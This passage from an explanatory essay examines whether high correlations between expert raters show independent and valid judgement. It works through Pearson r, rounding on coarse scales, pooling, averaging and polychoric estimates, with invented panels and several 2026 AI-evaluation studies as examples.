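# Whether correlated expert scores show independent and valid judgement

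## The argument and its terms

In a blind expert evaluation, several specialists score the same items without knowing who or what produced them. Researchers use this method when no instrument can measure the quality they care about, such as the soundness of a research idea or the thoroughness of a medical consultation. Specialists' time is expensive, so the panel often has only three to five members. Each member scores every item, commonly from 1 to 5, and the researchers must then persuade readers that the scores measure the intended quality.

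Many do so by comparing the experts with one another. They list each expert's scores for the items in the same order (the expert's *score vector*) and calculate the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, for each pair of experts. It runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when the two lists rise and fall together in a straight-line pattern. Three experts make three pairs and five make ten, so papers tend to report an average or a range. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, called r perhaps the most popular statistic for the consistency of two judges, and evaluations of AI systems in 2026 still report it.

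### Two conclusions from one number

The argument from high correlation reaches the more familiar conclusion, that a high r shows the scores are both independent and valid. Its proponents reason that chance would hardly produce such close agreement among experts who worked apart, so each expert must have seen the same real quality in the items. The reasoning is intuitive. If two witnesses who have never met both describe a tall man with a red beard, most people will believe he exists.

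The other conclusion is that the experts judged the items themselves, rather than copying from one another or applying a formula. A defender of the panel may support this with the argument from imperfect correlation, which starts from a value of r that is high but below 1, say 0.9. According to this argument, copied scores would match perfectly, so the small differences must come from people who made up their own minds, while the high value rules out careless or random marking.

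A panel's defender needs care in using both the argument from high correlation and the argument from imperfect correlation, because they conflict. A correlation of 0.99 is more reassuring than 0.90 under the first argument but less reassuring under the second. A correlation of 1 would be damning under the second. For both to hold, a rising correlation must at some point stop being reassuring and become suspicious, and the coefficient alone doesn't show where.

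Published papers sometimes come close to the argument from imperfect correlation without making it. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions fitted images, and the correlation between their scores averaged 0.654. The paper treats this as reasonable consistency even though the exact scores differed, but it does not infer that the participants must have judged for themselves.

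### Two papers from 2026

A study of university grading gives a nearly pure example of the argument from high correlation. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models could grade short exam answers in which students type commands for the Linux operating system. For comparison, three experienced instructors graded 1,200 answers from second-year computer engineering students. All three used the same detailed rubric, a written set of criteria and score levels. For each question, it listed acceptable solutions, common mistakes and the marks to deduct for them. The grading software hid each instructor's scores from the other two.

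The instructors' scores correlated at r = 0.949. Their *intraclass correlation* (ICC), a reliability measure based on an analysis of variance, was also 0.949. The form used here is lower when some markers are stricter than others. On questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, two instructors differed on average by 0.028 points. Most answers earned either almost no marks or nearly full marks, with 334 in the lowest tenth of the range and 521 in the highest.

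Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude from these figures that the instructors were exceptionally consistent in their "independent assessments", and that their grades form "a reliable and valid reference standard" for the AI graders. They then scored four models against this standard. Gemini 3.0 Pro, using the instructors' rubric, did best, with a correlation of 0.888.

The conclusion contains three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The software supports "independent", at least in the sense that nobody could look at a colleague's marks. The ICC supports "reliable". For "valid", the concluding sentence cites high correlation, high ICC, near-perfect agreement, small errors and little bias, all of which compare instructors with one another.

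The same calculation appears in work on brain scans, where much less depends on the result. In *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, Can, Tran and colleagues (2026) wrote software that turns measurements of brain regions into written scientific claims, such as that the thickness of a region is associated with performance on a cognitive test. Specialists in neuroscience, geriatrics and radiology each scored the same 60 claims from 1 to 5 for plausibility, clarity, faithfulness to the evidence and usefulness, and also scored their own confidence. For each of the five scales, the team calculated Pearson correlations between the reviewers' scores. The values ranged from 0.29 for usefulness to 0.53 for clarity.

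Can and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate and say that a panel from three specialties limits what they can conclude about clinical consensus. Their review protocol sets out the scales and the rules for accepting or rejecting a claim, but does not require reviewers to work separately. They still used the average human score as the standard for judging two AI reviewers. The low correlations do not clearly count against the panel. A radiologist and a geriatrician may have good reasons to differ over whether a claim is useful, and if they do, a higher r would have meant that one of them had not fully reported their own view.

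### What the words mean

Much of the trouble with both arguments comes from words that cover more than one thing. "Independent" is the worst of them.

*Blind evaluation* means scoring without knowing who or what produced each item, as when someone tastes wine from unlabelled glasses. In *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026), faculty members and students at Tsinghua University rated 3,200 anonymised answers from four AI systems without seeing any automated score. Blinding keeps a producer's reputation from influencing the scores, but it doesn't make the raters independent of each other, since two tasters with unlabelled glasses can still talk.

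*Procedural independence* means that raters neither saw nor discussed one another's scores before giving their own. For example, visitors at a village fair are procedurally independent when they guess the weight of a cake on folded slips of paper. The two experts in *SimuVerity* (2026), a test of AI agents that build engineering models, also met this condition, since they did not discuss their ratings and saw no scores from the automatic grader. The instructors in the Linux study met it too, though the paper calls their software a "blind" interface, an example of how writers confuse blinding with keeping raters separate.

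*Error independence* is a stronger condition. It holds when, for items of the same true quality, one rater's error doesn't help predict another's. Two neighbours who set their watches by the same church clock without speaking are procedurally independent, but if the clock is ten minutes slow, both watches will be too. Researchers can guarantee procedural independence by keeping raters apart, but they have to test for error independence in the data. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) tested ten experts and found that 44 of the 45 pairs disagreed less often than expected if their errors were independent. The paper attributes this to a criterion that the experts shared.

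"Independent" is also used more loosely. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with expert judgment on executive decisions, found that evaluators correlated at 0.52 when they used a checklist and at 0.29 when they gave rubric scores. It concludes that checklist results are somewhat more "independent of the particular evaluator". In this sense, a result is more independent when it matters less who does the scoring, so evaluators who behaved identically would make it as independent as possible. The argument from high correlation instead needs evaluators who are independent of one another, which in some cases is nearly the opposite.

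*Mechanically homogeneous scoring* produces similar scores through copying, a formula, a common tool or near-constant marking, rather than through each expert judging the item. For example, two teachers who give 8 out of 10 to every notebook that arrives on time will give very similar marks, even if neither has opened a notebook.

The remaining terms describe the scores. *Association* means that raters' scores rise and fall together, whatever their levels. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer on the same wall are perfectly associated but almost never show the same number. *Agreement* means that raters give the same item the same or nearly the same score, as when two kitchen scales both show 500 grams for one bag of flour. Stemler illustrates the difference with two judges, one of whom gives a 3 to a group of essays that the other gives a 1. The judges don't agree on how to apply the scale,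 but anyone who knows one judge's score can predict the other's.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues write that strong association is necessary for agreement but not sufficient. In a small example from their own results, with correlations near 0.95, one instructor would have failed 39.1 per cent of the students and another 44.8 per cent, a difference that matters more than the correlation for a student near the pass mark.

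*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the items rather than between raters or chance. Readings from a bathroom scale are reliable if they differ because the people weighed differ, not because the needle sticks. Everyday usage is looser, as in *Inter-rater reliability*, a glossary entry from CAEP, which accredits teacher training in the United States. It defines the term as the degree to which judges agree, and counts it as high when they reach the same or very similar decisions. Stemler objected to such usage in 2004, arguing that describing interrater reliability as a single concept is imprecise at best, because each family of statistics implies a different way of combining the judges' scores.

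*Validity* is how well the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog for people who work with human-labelled data, also uses the example of a bathroom scale. If someone uses the scale to judge people's height, repeated weighings will give steady readings, and weight does correlate with height, but the scale still measures weight. The post treats reliability as an upper limit on validity, because a scale that gives a different answer every minute cannot measure anything well.

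### What rests on such panels

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) bases the claim in its title on raters who scored consultations in simulated cases without knowing whether a person or a machine had conducted them. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92, and the single-rater ICC was between 0.53 and 0.57. The authors took the difference as a sign that raters agreed more on how the consultations ranked than on how high to score them, and averaged two ratings for each consultation. If those scores do not track good audiology, the comparison with human audiologists is meaningless, however large the AI's lead.

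Panels also set the standard for automatic graders, which may then score far more items than any expert will read. RAND, the American research organisation, describes expert grading as slow and expensive enough to hold back the evaluation of language models at scale. So a few experts grade a sample, a language model grades the same sample, and if their scores match well enough, the model grades the rest.

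In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the paper takes this as support for using the model as a judge. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters gave scores from 0 to 2 to a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy. The paper reports strong agreement among the raters and calls their consensus a "stable reference" for an AI judge.

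*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) interprets a nearly identical pattern of results much more cautiously. Experts and two AI judges marked whether answers stated particular claims. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, a *chance-corrected coefficient*, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected if raters scored at random. Agreement between two experts averaged 0.48, while the AI judges' agreement with the experts was higher, at 0.59 and 0.55. The paper declines to call the judges superior and describes the result as alignment "with a noisy panel". The experts also fell short of the level of agreement that the paper had set in advance as a condition for calling a judge adequate.

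A paper can report high agreement without claiming that the scores are valid. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists applied one rubric to 20 posts about suicide risk without seeing one another's labels. Their weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, all exceeded 0.93. *Beyond the Flag* concluded only that clinicians other than the rubric's author could understand it. The Linux study had a similar design and a similar figure, on many more items, and concluded that the grades were valid.

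How much a correlation between experts' scores can show depends on several questions that these papers mostly do not address. What does r measure, and which differences between two experts leave it unchanged? What happens to it on a five-point scale, or when nearly all the scores are high? Which statistics suit a panel of three to five experts? Can any correlation distinguish experts who share an insight from experts who share a mistake, or from experts who copied? How much of the agreement comes from using the same rubric? If the correlation cannot show whether the experts worked honestly or whether their scores are valid, what evidence could?

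## What a Pearson correlation between two experts measures

The Pearson coefficient compares how far two experts' scores lie from each expert's own average. Suppose experts x and y both score n items. For each item, take x's score minus x's mean, take y's score minus y's mean, and multiply the two differences. The product is positive if both experts placed the item above their averages or both placed it below, and negative if they placed it on opposite sides. The coefficient is the sum of these products divided by a measure of how widely the two sets of scores vary:

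r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two experts' mean scores, and Σ means adding up over all items. Dividing by the denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. If one expert gives every item the same score, the denominator is zero and r is undefined.

### Three experts and eight reports

In an invented example, experts A, B and C each score eight reports from 1 to 5, and a report passes if it scores at least 4.

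| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.875 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.875 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.375 | 4 |

For A and C, the eight products add up to 7.375. The squared differences from the mean add up to 8.875 for A and 7.875 for C, and the square root of 8.875 × 7.875 is 8.36. So r(A,C) = 7.375 / 8.36 = 0.88.

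B gives every report one point more than A, so B's mean is also one point higher and each of B's differences from the mean equals A's. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, and r(A,B) = 1.00. Because A and B have identical differences, r(B,C) equals r(A,C), which is 0.88.

A's and B's scores correlate perfectly, but the two never give a report the same score. C's scores correlate less strongly with theirs, but C matches A on four reports and B on the other four.

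### Level and spread

Subtracting each expert's mean removes any difference in strictness, so A and B come out as identical even though one passes three reports and the other passes five.

Dividing by the standard deviations also removes differences in spread. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Illustration of inferiority of using a Pearson correlation to assess absolute agreement* uses a rater who gives every subject exactly half the score that a colleague gives. Their correlation is 1, although they seriously disagree. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, called it misleading to use correlation to judge whether a new medical instrument can replace an old one. A guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, compares a dataset with an altered version in which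 one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones relative to the other. The rank correlation, which is related to r but uses only the order of the scores, was 0.93 for the original data and 0.94 for the altered data.

Spread matters most when researchers average the experts' scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners separately scored the same 15 essay answers out of 10, all from a mock Thai bar exam. One examiner averaged 4.67 and the other two about 6.3. The strict examiner's scores also had a standard deviation of 2.90, compared with 1.45 and 1.49 for the others. In a simple average, the strict examiner therefore has about twice as much influence on the ranking as either colleague. Stemler pointed out that adding points to a severe judge's scores cannot correct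 a difference in spread.

### What the coefficient assumes

The most basic assumption of a Pearson correlation is that the two experts' scores have a straight-line relation. If an expert D gives a report a 5 when A gives it a 4, and a 1 otherwise, A's score predicts D's exactly. But r(A,D) is 0.83, lower than the 0.88 between A and C, who differ on half the reports.

The items must also differ enough in quality. If the panel had received only the five best reports (4 to 8), r(A,C) would fall from 0.88 to 0.65, even though A and C would be no worse at judging and would give the same score to a larger share of the reports (three out of five instead of four out of eight). For this reason, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, grouped items into quality bands and did not use agreement within a band as evidence of validity. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study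 of how people and models judge long AI-written answers, found a similar effect in preference judgments. Agreement was substantially higher when people compared three clearly different systems than when they compared six, several of them close in quality.

A single unusual item can instead raise r. Suppose two experts give eight decent reports 4s and 5s, and their scores are unrelated, so r is 0. Add one dreadful report that both score 1, and r becomes 0.84. Their agreement that the ninth report is dreadful is useful to know, but they still don't agree on which of the others are better. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) demonstrated the effect in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* by adding one point to 19 uncorrelated ones and moving it further and further away, which increased r. They advise reviewers to look closely at any correlation reported without a scatterplot.

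Unusual items can also lower r. In three of the Thai answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not specify how many marks to deduct for this. The strict examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Over all 15 answers, the strict examiner's correlations with the others are 0.61 and 0.43, which suggests that this examiner generally judged answers differently. Without the three disputed answers they are 0.88 and 0.83, higher than the 0.75 between the other two examiners, who had seemed to agree more closely. One specific disagreement about the law had lowered the strict examiner's correlations for the whole exam.

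Finally, the usual measures of uncertainty for r assume that items are independent. The 15 Thai answers came from five candidates, each answering three questions, so they contain less information than 15 answers from 15 people. Makin and Orban de Xivry give an example in which researchers measure ten people before and after a treatment. With ten people, r has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the researchers wrongly treat the 20 measurements as coming from 20 people, the threshold falls to 0.44.

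### What eight reports can establish

Even if every assumption holds, a correlation from eight items is a rough estimate. The usual way to find its margin of error is the Fisher transformation, which converts r into a quantity z whose errors follow an approximately normal curve:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.88, Fisher's z is about 1.39. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.447 for eight reports. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.51 to 2.26. Converted back to correlations, these limits are 0.47 and 0.98. The panel's data are thus compatible with anything from a loose to a nearly perfect correlation between the two experts' scores.

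The interval around a correlation narrows slowly as the number of items grows. *FindLink* (2026), which presents an AI system for answering questions from scientific papers, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 12 systems and reports r = 0.958, with an interval of 0.854 to 0.989. For the 1,200 exam answers in the Linux study, the interval around 0.949 would be only 0.943 to 0.954 if the answers were independent. Each student answered several questions, so the true interval is somewhat wider.

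High correlations also occur by chance in small samples. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables and examined the correlations that passed the usual significance test. These ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations, and from 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. Only a large correlation can pass the test in a small study, so its size does not show that it is real.

The three correlations on the example panel (1.00, 0.88 and 0.88) depend on one another, because they all come from the same eight reports and each expert's scores are used in two of the correlations. Neither the three values nor their average of 0.92 should therefore be read as three separate confirmations. If C had a bad day, both correlations involving C would fall. The values also constrain one another. Once r(A,B) is 1, r(A,C) and r(B,C) have to be equal, and if A correlated at 0.9 with both B and C, r(B,C)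 would have to be at least 0.62. *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients* (1992) gives a test for whether two people's scores correlate equally well with a third person's, and its formula accounts for this dependence by including the correlation between those two people. With five experts the overlap is greater, since ten pairwise values come from only five lists of scores.

### Pooling different groups

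Evaluations of AI systems often calculate one correlation across answers from both strong and weak systems. Suppose two experts score equal numbers of answers from two systems. Within each system, each expert's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two experts' scores correlate at 0.2. But both experts score the better system 1.35 points higher on average.

Within each system, the variance (the average squared difference from the mean) is 0.5² = 0.25, and the covariance (the average product of the two experts' differences from the mean) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each system's mean is 0.675 points from the overall mean, which adds 0.675² = 0.456 to both the variance and the covariance. The pooled r is therefore (0.05 + 0.456) / (0.25 + 0.456) = 0.72.

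Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, gives the general formula and a more extreme example. Two groups of 100 points had correlations of 0.01 and 0.08, but because one group was centred on 40 and the other on 43, the pooled correlation was 0.76. Pooling can also hide a correlation. When the groups differed on only one of the two variables, pooling lowered the correlation from 0.72 in each group to 0.20. A panel would produce that result if one expert thought the second system much better and the other saw no difference.

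The pooled correlation of 0.72 is a fair measure of whether the experts can tell a good system from a bad one. It is weak evidence of whether they can tell a good answer from a better one by the same system. The relevant figure for that is 0.2.

### Averaging before correlating

Two raters' average scores usually correlate more strongly than their single scores, because averaging removes much of each rater's random error and keeps the differences that raters share. Suppose half the variation in each rater's single scores comes from real differences between systems, which both raters see, and half from that rater's own random error. Single scores will then correlate at 0.5. If each rater averages 24 scores per system, the error variance falls to 1/24 of its size, and the averages correlate at 1 / (1 + 1/24), or 0.96.

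The 0.958 correlation in *FindLink* came from system averages over 24 questions, so agreement on single answers could still be quite modest. *FindLink* warns that high correlation does not make the AI judge and the reviewers interchangeable on individual items. One system, Hunyuan-7B, averaged 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge, yet the overall correlation was still above 0.95.

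*PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends scientific papers, shows the same tendency. Its automatic scores correlated with human ratings at 0.86 over 36 individual recommendation lists and at 0.96 over 14 model-level scores. The two figures come from different experiments, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found a correlation among AI judges of 0.99 for model averages and 0.72 for single texts.

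Averaging over raters has a similar effect and can make an AI judge look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts gave ratings from 1 to 5. The 120 pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.158, while an AI judge correlated at 0.715 with the experts' consensus. The paper uses the human figure as a benchmark for the judge, but that figure compares individual experts with each other, while the judge is compared with an average of 16 experts. If all pairs of experts were about equally correlated, one expert would correlate with the average of the other 15 at about 0.34. The judge's correlation is still well above that, but by a smaller margin.

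### When only the order matters

Some researchers have a good reason for choosing r. In *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, van Eersel, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2016) tested whether students learn more from trying to recall a text than from rereading it. Each student did both with different texts, then answered 24 questions that applied the ideas to a new field. Three people separately marked a sample of the answers as right or wrong. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for students tested after five minutes and 0.74 for those tested after a week.

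The paper argues that kappa is unnecessarily strict here because comparing average scores only requires the markers to be consistent. It therefore also reports correlations between two markers' total scores, which were 0.97 and 0.93. This argument suits the design because one author marked all the remaining answers, and a marker who is equally harsh on everyone lowers both averages but leaves the difference between them about the same.

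However, the two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each total is the sum of 24 answers, so some of the rise from kappa to r comes from the averaging described above. The p-value reported with the correlation of 0.93 is consistent with a sample of only about seven students, which gives a Fisher interval of 0.59 to 0.99.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistent raters are enough if researchers want to pick the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but that raters must agree on the scores themselves if researchers want every face above a fixed score. On the example panel, A and B choose the same three best reports but disagree about which reports pass.

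Consistency is also not enough when several raters divide the work. *Video feedback compared to treatment as usual* (Høivik, Lydersen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of video-based guidance for families with parent–child interaction problems. Four trained coders scored recordings of parents with their children on a scale from 42 to 174. To check reliability, two coders scored each of 36 recordings, with each of the six possible pairs scoring six. The pairwise correlations averaged 0.63, but the ICC, which here also reflects differences in strictness, was 0.46.

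Differences in the coders' severity explain little of the gap, since removing them from the calculation raises the ICC only to 0.50. Pooling scores from before and after treatment probably explains some of the rest. Average scores rose from about 138 before treatment to 149 shortly afterwards, and the ICC adjusts for this change while r does not. Chance could explain the remainder, since a correlation of 0.63 from 36 recordings has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.79.

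Even so, the standard deviation of the coders' severity was about 4.8 points, while the treatment raised scores by 8.5 points. If the strictest coder had scored most of the treated families, much of the measured effect could have disappeared, and r would not have revealed the problem. The coders did not know which families had received the treatment, which made such an uneven assignment less likely.

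## Coarse scales and bunched scores

The coders in the family trial scored on a scale from 42 to 174. Most expert panels have only five possible scores, so an expert who thinks a report is worth 3.6 has to give it a 4. This rounding usually lowers the correlation between two experts' scores.

### What rounding does

Suppose two experts form fine-grained judgements that correlate at ρ, and each then rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding 3.6 up to 4 adds an error of 0.4, and rounding 3.3 down to 3 adds an error of −0.3. *Symmetric and Asymmetric Rounding* (Schneeweiss, Komlos and Ahmad, 2006) shows that such errors are usually spread almost evenly between −h/2 and h/2, where h is the distance between neighbouring points on the scale. Evenly spread errors have a variance of h²/12, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for whole-number scores.

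If s is the standard deviation of an expert's judgements before rounding, the variance of the expert's scores therefore grows from s² to about s² + h²/12. The covariance between the two experts hardly changes, because one expert's rounding errors have almost nothing to do with the other's judgements. With the same top and a larger bottom, the fraction shrinks:

r ≈ ρ / (1 + h²/12s²)

For a true correlation of 0.90 and whole-number scores, the formula gives a correlation of 0.83 between the scores if the judgements have a standard deviation of one point, and 0.68 if the standard deviation is half a point. The correlation falls more when the judgements cover fewer steps of the scale, as when experts see only small differences between items.

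Researchers can also apply the formula in reverse, subtracting 1/12 from each expert's variance. On the example panel, this raises r(A,C) from 0.88 to about 0.95. Eight reports are too few for a precise correction, but rounding alone could account for more than half of the gap between 0.88 and 1. This matters for the argument from imperfect correlation, because a defender of the panel would take that gap as a sign that A and C judged independently.

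### When the formula fails

The formula is an approximation. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (An, 2021) finds that it holds for smooth, symmetric distributions whose spread is large enough compared with the rounding step. Schneeweiss and colleagues find that the step can be up to about two standard deviations for normally distributed data, but must be much smaller for skewed data. Scores on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of half a point are at the limit for normal data.

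Another problem is that the two experts' rounding errors are related when their judgements are very close. If both put a report at about 3.6, for example, both round up by about the same amount. If their judgements are identical, so are their rounded scores, and r is 1 however coarse the scale. The table compares the formula with an exact calculation for normally distributed judgements that correlate at 0.90, ignoring the ends of the scale.

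| Standard deviation of judgements | Average judgement | Formula | Exact r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 points | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 points | 4.0 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 points | 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The experts in the last two rows judge equally well, and only the position of the typical item differs. When the typical item is at 4.0, nearly every item gets a 4 and the few exceptions determine the correlation. At 4.5, half the items fall on each side of the boundary between 4 and 5, so the scores preserve more information.

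Category boundaries can distort other statistics in either direction. Lemon (2009), in *On the perils of categorizing responses*, took two groups of 100 numbers whose difference was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, sorted the numbers into categories, and moved the boundaries 0.1 at a time. The p-value for the difference ranged from 0.021 to 0.53.

### How much it matters in practice

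Bollen and Barb (1981), in *Pearson's R and Coarsely Categorized Measures*, simulated pairs of continuous variables and cut them into categories. The correlation fell most with few categories. Researchers often cite the paper to justify treating scales of five or more points as continuous.

Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper (2009), in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, thought the loss at five points was still worth correcting. They recommended dividing the observed correlation by a factor for each scale, which is 0.943 for five points, so a true correlation of 0.50 between two five-point scales appears as 0.44. They estimated that coarse scales had lowered correlations by about 13 per cent on average in 19 published studies from management and psychology journals. In their simulations, a true correlation of 0.90 became 0.81 with six points and 0.76 with four.

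These factors assume that the judgements range over the whole scale. The factor for a five-point scale divides a span of six standard deviations into five equal steps, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A panel that gives almost everything a 4 or a 5 can lose much more of its correlation, so a correction based only on the number of points will be wrong for it. The factors are also less exact at high correlations. For two-point scales and a true correlation of 0.90, they predict an observed correlation of 0.60, while the simulation gave 0.71.

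Using several criteria doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. When Aguinis and colleagues summed as many as 15 ratings of the same quality, the loss was the same as with one rating, because an expert who judges a report at 4.4 rounds down to 4 every time. But their simulated raters had no random error. If an expert's judgement wavers between 4.2 and 4.7, some ratings round up and others down, and part of the rounding error cancels out.

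Research funders rank grant proposals by experts' scores. Visscher and Yengo (2023), in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy*, calculated the correlation between an assessor's score on a coarse scale and the same assessor's underlying judgement. It was 0.958 with five points, 0.976 with seven and 0.987 with ten. When two assessors both use five points, the loss applies twice, so a correlation of 0.90 between their judgements would become about 0.83 between their scores. When the simulated assessors kept too close to the middle of the five-point scale, the correlation between score and judgement fell only from 0.958 to 0.944.

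Visscher and Yengo conclude that funders gain little from a scale with more than five points. A single assessor's reliability in grant review is typically only 0.2 to 0.5, so adding assessors improves the ranking much more. This is good advice for panels whose scores are spread across the scale, but it is harder to apply when scores pile up at the top. Even the simulated assessors who kept to the middle gave 3.7 per cent of proposals the lowest score and another 3.7 per cent the highest, and their scores were symmetrical.

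### One bad item among the good

When nearly all the scores are 4s and 5s, one dreadful report can raise r from 0 to above 0.8. To see where the increase comes from, suppose two raters score ten items as follows:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Second rater | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

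On the first nine items, each rater gives three 5s, but only one item gets a 5 from both. That is the overlap to expect if they had assigned their 5s at random, and r is 0. Adding the tenth item raises r to 0.83.

Both raters average exactly 4 over the ten items, so a score of 4 contributes nothing, a 5 is one point above the mean and the 1 is three points below it. The products of the two raters' differences from the mean add up to 10, with 9 coming from item 10 and 1 from item 1. The squared differences add up to 12 for each rater, so r = 10/12, or 0.83. This value depends mainly on how harshly both raters marked item 10. If both had given it a 2, r would have been 0.71, and with a 3 it would have been 0.44.

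The lowest item has less effect on statistics based on order. The Spearman correlation, which replaces scores with ranks, is 0.36 for the ten items. Kendall's tau-b, which counts pairs of items that the raters put in the same or opposite order and adjusts for ties, is 0.33. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, found that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients led to the same conclusion about reliability in virtually all of their simulated and real data. A gap as wide as that between a Pearson correlation of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.36 is therefore unusual and a useful warning. Recalculating r without the lowest item is quick and shows the problem directly.

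The Linux exam used a large marking scale but has a milder version of the same problem, because most answers earned either almost no marks or nearly full marks. Any competent instructor can tell a working command from a blank or hopeless answer, and those easy cases raise r a great deal. The high correlation between instructors therefore gives limited information about how consistently they awarded partial credit, which is harder.

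### Ties, ceilings and constant raters

Coarse scales produce ties, and a tie doesn't show which of the two items the expert preferred. In the example above, each rater ties 18 of the 36 pairs among the first nine items. The raters may have had a clear favourite among the six items they scored 4, but their scores don't show it.

A ceiling makes this worse. If an AI system writes good reports and the top score is 5, experts have to give the same 5 to a report they think adequate for the purpose and to one they think brilliant. Their scores will then correlate weakly even if they agree closely about which reports are brilliant. Experts can also use different numbers of points on the scale. Expert D, for example, gave only 1s and 5s, and D's scores correlated at just 0.83 with A's. *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* makes the general point that r cannot reach 1 when researchers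 cut two perfectly related variables into different numbers of categories.

If an expert gives every item a 5, that expert's correlation with each other expert is undefined. Leaving these pairs out of the panel's average correlation makes agreement look better than it was, because the average then ignores the one person who did not distinguish between the items at all.

When experts give almost every report the same score, r can be calculated but is unstable. Suppose two experts score 20 reports, and each gives nineteen 5s and one 4. If they give the 4 to the same report, r is 1. If they give it to different reports, r is −0.05, even though they agree on 18 of the 20. Chance-corrected coefficients have a similar problem when most scores are the same.

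### Low correlations from copied scores

A low r on a coarse scale can thus occur when experts agree closely, but also when they did no judging. Suppose two raters paste eight reports into the same AI grader, which returns 3.6, 3.8, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.7, 4.9 and 5.0. One rater rounds to the nearest whole number and enters 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. The other drops the decimals and enters 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5.

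Both raters' scores come from the same eight numbers, and neither rater needed to read a report. Their scores still match on only three reports and correlate at 0.63, which many papers would describe as moderate agreement between people with their own views. The argument that imperfect correlation shows independent judgement assumes that copied scores match perfectly, but they may not if raters copy finer-grained numbers and round them differently.

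### Estimating the correlation before rounding

The *polychoric correlation* estimates how strongly the underlying judgements correlate. It assumes that each expert has a continuous, normally distributed judgement of every item and uses cut-off points to turn it into a score. The calculation first estimates each expert's cut-offs from how often the expert uses each score. If an expert gives 10 per cent of items a 1, the cut-off between 1 and 2 lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The calculation then finds the correlation between the two sets of judgements that makes the observed combinations of scores most likely. The version for two-category scores is the *tetrachoric correlation*.

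The polychoric estimate is usually higher than Pearson's r. For a table of five-point scores in Linacre's *Correlation Coefficients*, r is 0.61 and the polychoric value is 0.67. In simulations with 500 observations and five categories, *smartcor* (2026), which presents a tool for choosing correlation methods, found the polychoric estimate almost unbiased, while r was consistently too low.

Few expert panels have 500 items. Two five-point scales have 25 possible combinations of scores, and eight reports leave at least 17 of them empty. Brown and Benedetti found significant bias even with only two categories per rater when the rarest combination occurred fewer than five times. In the ten-item example, the combination of two 5s occurs once. The normality assumption can also fail, as it clearly does when one report is terrible and the other nine are good, and Linacre warns that the estimate may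 then be far off. Rhemtulla, Brosseau-Liard and Savalei, in *When Can Categorical Variables Be Treated as Continuous?*, found that methods designed for categories did best with fewer than five categories, but were more sensitive to small samples and to judgements that were not normally distributed.

### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100
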